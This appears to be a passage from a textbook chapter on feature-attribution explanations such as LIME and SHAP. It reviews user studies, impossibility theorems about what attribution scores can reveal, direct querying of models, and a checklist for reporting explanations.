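In the first, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chose between two classifiers that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. The other was trained on the posts with many of the misleading words removed. The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to test which classifier did better on new material.

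| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at accuracy on the posts would choose the wrong classifier. The 100 participants in each version of the experiment instead saw explanations of six documents, with six words in each explanation. They were good at finding the better classifier with either LIME or the greedy method, and did better with LIME. They also did better when a program chose documents whose explanations together covered many important words without repeating them. No group made the choice from the documents alone, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations helped.

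In the second experiment, participants improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each marked words in ten explanations, which led to ten retrained classifiers. Five new people worked on each of those, producing 50 classifiers, and five more worked on each of the 50, producing 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants did not know those pages existed. The three rounds together took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier. The experiment compared two ways of picking documents for LIME to explain, so it is unclear whether people could have found the words to ignore as quickly from a plain list of common words.

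For the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

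| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but every student saw the photographs twice. No group saw them twice without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the second look. People also recognize this kind of fault at once. Someone who sees that a loan model relies on "age between 30 and 45" cannot tell so easily whether that is a mistake.

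#### Predicting what the model will do

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, tested understanding more directly by asking 122 computer science students to predict a model's outputs. Each student got seven examples with the model's predictions and had eight minutes to predict four more with pencil and paper. They then did a second set, in which the seven examples also came with a Shapley value for every feature.

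In one task, how often crickets chirp depended only on temperature, not on the cricket's length or the humidity. In the other, the share of insects killed depended on the type and amount of insecticide but not on temperature. Some students did the same task both times, and others switched tasks the second time. The researchers ranked the students' errors, giving smaller errors lower ranks.

| Group and task | Students per condition | Average rank without scores | Average rank with scores |
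|---|---|---|---|
| First-years, same task twice, crickets | 28 | 36.00 | 20.00 |
| First-years, same task twice, insecticide | 28 | 29.50 | 26.50 |
| First-years, two different tasks, crickets | 26 | 30.75 | 21.25 |
| First-years, two different tasks, insecticide | 26 | 28.25 | 23.75 |
| Fourth-years, two different tasks, crickets | 7 | 7.75 | 6.62 |
| Fourth-years, two different tasks, insecticide | 7 | 8.30 | 5.70 |

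All six differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, although the difference for one of the two smallest groups only just reaches it. Among the first-years, the scores helped more with the crickets, probably because the zeros for length and humidity showed that only temperature mattered.

The scores always came with the second set of tasks, so practice could account for part of the improvement. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider this unlikely because the tasks were simple and short, but no group did both sets without scores. The models also had only three features. The cricket model is additive, so EXPLAIN would have given the same scores, and that result is therefore not specific to Shapley values.

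These studies are old. Sarpong and Commey wrote in 2026 that tests with experts on real tasks remain rare, although such tests are often the most relevant to decisions.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Even perfectly computed scores may not contain the answer a user wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

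- **Complete:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a reference distribution.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value, for example whether raising an applicant's income a little would raise the chance of a loan. If the model could be any function in a rich class that includes ordinary neural networks, no rule for answering such questions from the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

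The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the instance. Suppose a model depends on one feature, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the applicant's value is 5. As the value goes from 4 to 6, the output rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in one version of the model and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in another. Both versions output 0.5 at the instance. Outside that range, their outputs can be set so that each version averages 0.3 overall. The two properties then force the score to be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for both versions, even though the applicant should raise the value under one and lower it under the other.

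Completeness and linearity coexist in SHAP, although Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe this theorem as a proof that they cannot. The theorem limits the conclusions that people can draw from such scores.

Single-swap effects and LIME's coefficients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, but they also fail on similar examples. EXPLAIN's single-swap effect in the example is also 0.2. LIME with bins compares average outputs between bins, so it cannot show whether the output rises or falls within the instance's own bin.

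The theorem describes the worst case, which real models might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For each feature, they checked whether the scores showed which direction of change in the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They found the correct answers by moving the feature up to 10% of its range in either direction and running the model.

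SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and two gradient methods did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. This experiment's version of LIME drew 100 copies close to the instance and did not use bins, which suits a question about small changes better than the package's default. On images, it treated each pixel as a feature. The smallest images have 784 pixels, far too many to estimate their effects from 100 copies, so LIME's failure there is weak evidence about its usual version, which uses patches of pixels as features.

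#### When an explanation narrows nothing down

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to knowing the prediction. They start with all the functions the model could be and keep those that match its output at x. They then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step leaves a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

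Suppose a user knows only that the model is a smooth function and learns that its slope at x is 3. This rules out every function with a different slope there, but the remaining functions can bend right next to x, so they are as flexible as the original set. If an explanation has to reduce this flexibility to be informative, then gradients are generally uninformative for differentiable functions, as is SHAP for decision trees. Both become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its slopes change slowly or its trees are shallow.

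Günther and colleagues count LIME as an approximate gradient. This fits versions of LIME that use copies very close to the instance, but the default version for tables averages over most of the data's range, so the result for gradients does not carry over to it directly. They also suggest that a company could state how quickly its model's output can change, or vouch for an explanation over a whole region around the instance, and this practical advice still applies.

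#### Rankings that depend on retraining

Caraker and colleagues proved a different limit, with the proof checked by the software Lean. It concerns global rankings of features that carry much the same information, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. Training a model twice with different random seeds can give two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio. Unless it declares a tie, a ranking must therefore change between the two models or be wrong for one of them.

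In their survey, 68% of 77 public datasets had unstable rankings of this kind. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. The average describes which features models trained on the data tend to use, but a borrower was judged by only one such model. The theorem doesn't rule out a correct ranking for a single trained model.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, a program can try random values near the feature's current one and report sensitivity if the output changes. This test never reports sensitivity to a feature that has no effect, and its chance of finding a real effect grows with the number of values tried.

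The number of queries required depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05. Their formula then gives a detection rate of 92% with five queries for a single feature. For ten features that may change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

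Changing one feature at a time traces part of that feature's response curve. This older design is therefore a good way to answer questions about a single feature, as long as the user looks at the outputs themselves and the changed values are realistic.

### What to report with an explanation

Since no test settles whether an explanation is right, readers need to know how it was produced. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature scores, which they offer as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies it to LIME with default settings on tabular data with ten numerical features.

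| Item | Example for LIME |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Random forest, probability of flu |
| Features and how they are displayed | Ten columns in quartile bins, signed coefficients |
| Reference data | The training table that supplied the bins |
| Replacement distribution | Independent draws for each feature |
| Sampling design | 5,000 random copies, kernel width 0.75 × √10 |
| Mathematical guarantees | Unused features get about zero; coefficients need not add up to the prediction |
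| Approximation and randomness | Random seed, ridge penalty of 1, variation over repeated runs |
| Sanity check | Change in the explanation after randomizing the model or the training labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity or a deletion test, plus agreement for slightly changed instances |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Correlated columns, suspected interactions |

The first seven items let someone else reproduce the explanation and see which question it answers. The faithfulness item is easier to exploit because it requires only one measure and lets the author choose it. Measures of faithfulness often disagree, so an author could run several and publish the most flattering result. Reporting every measure tried, along with the score of a random ranking on each, would make that harder.
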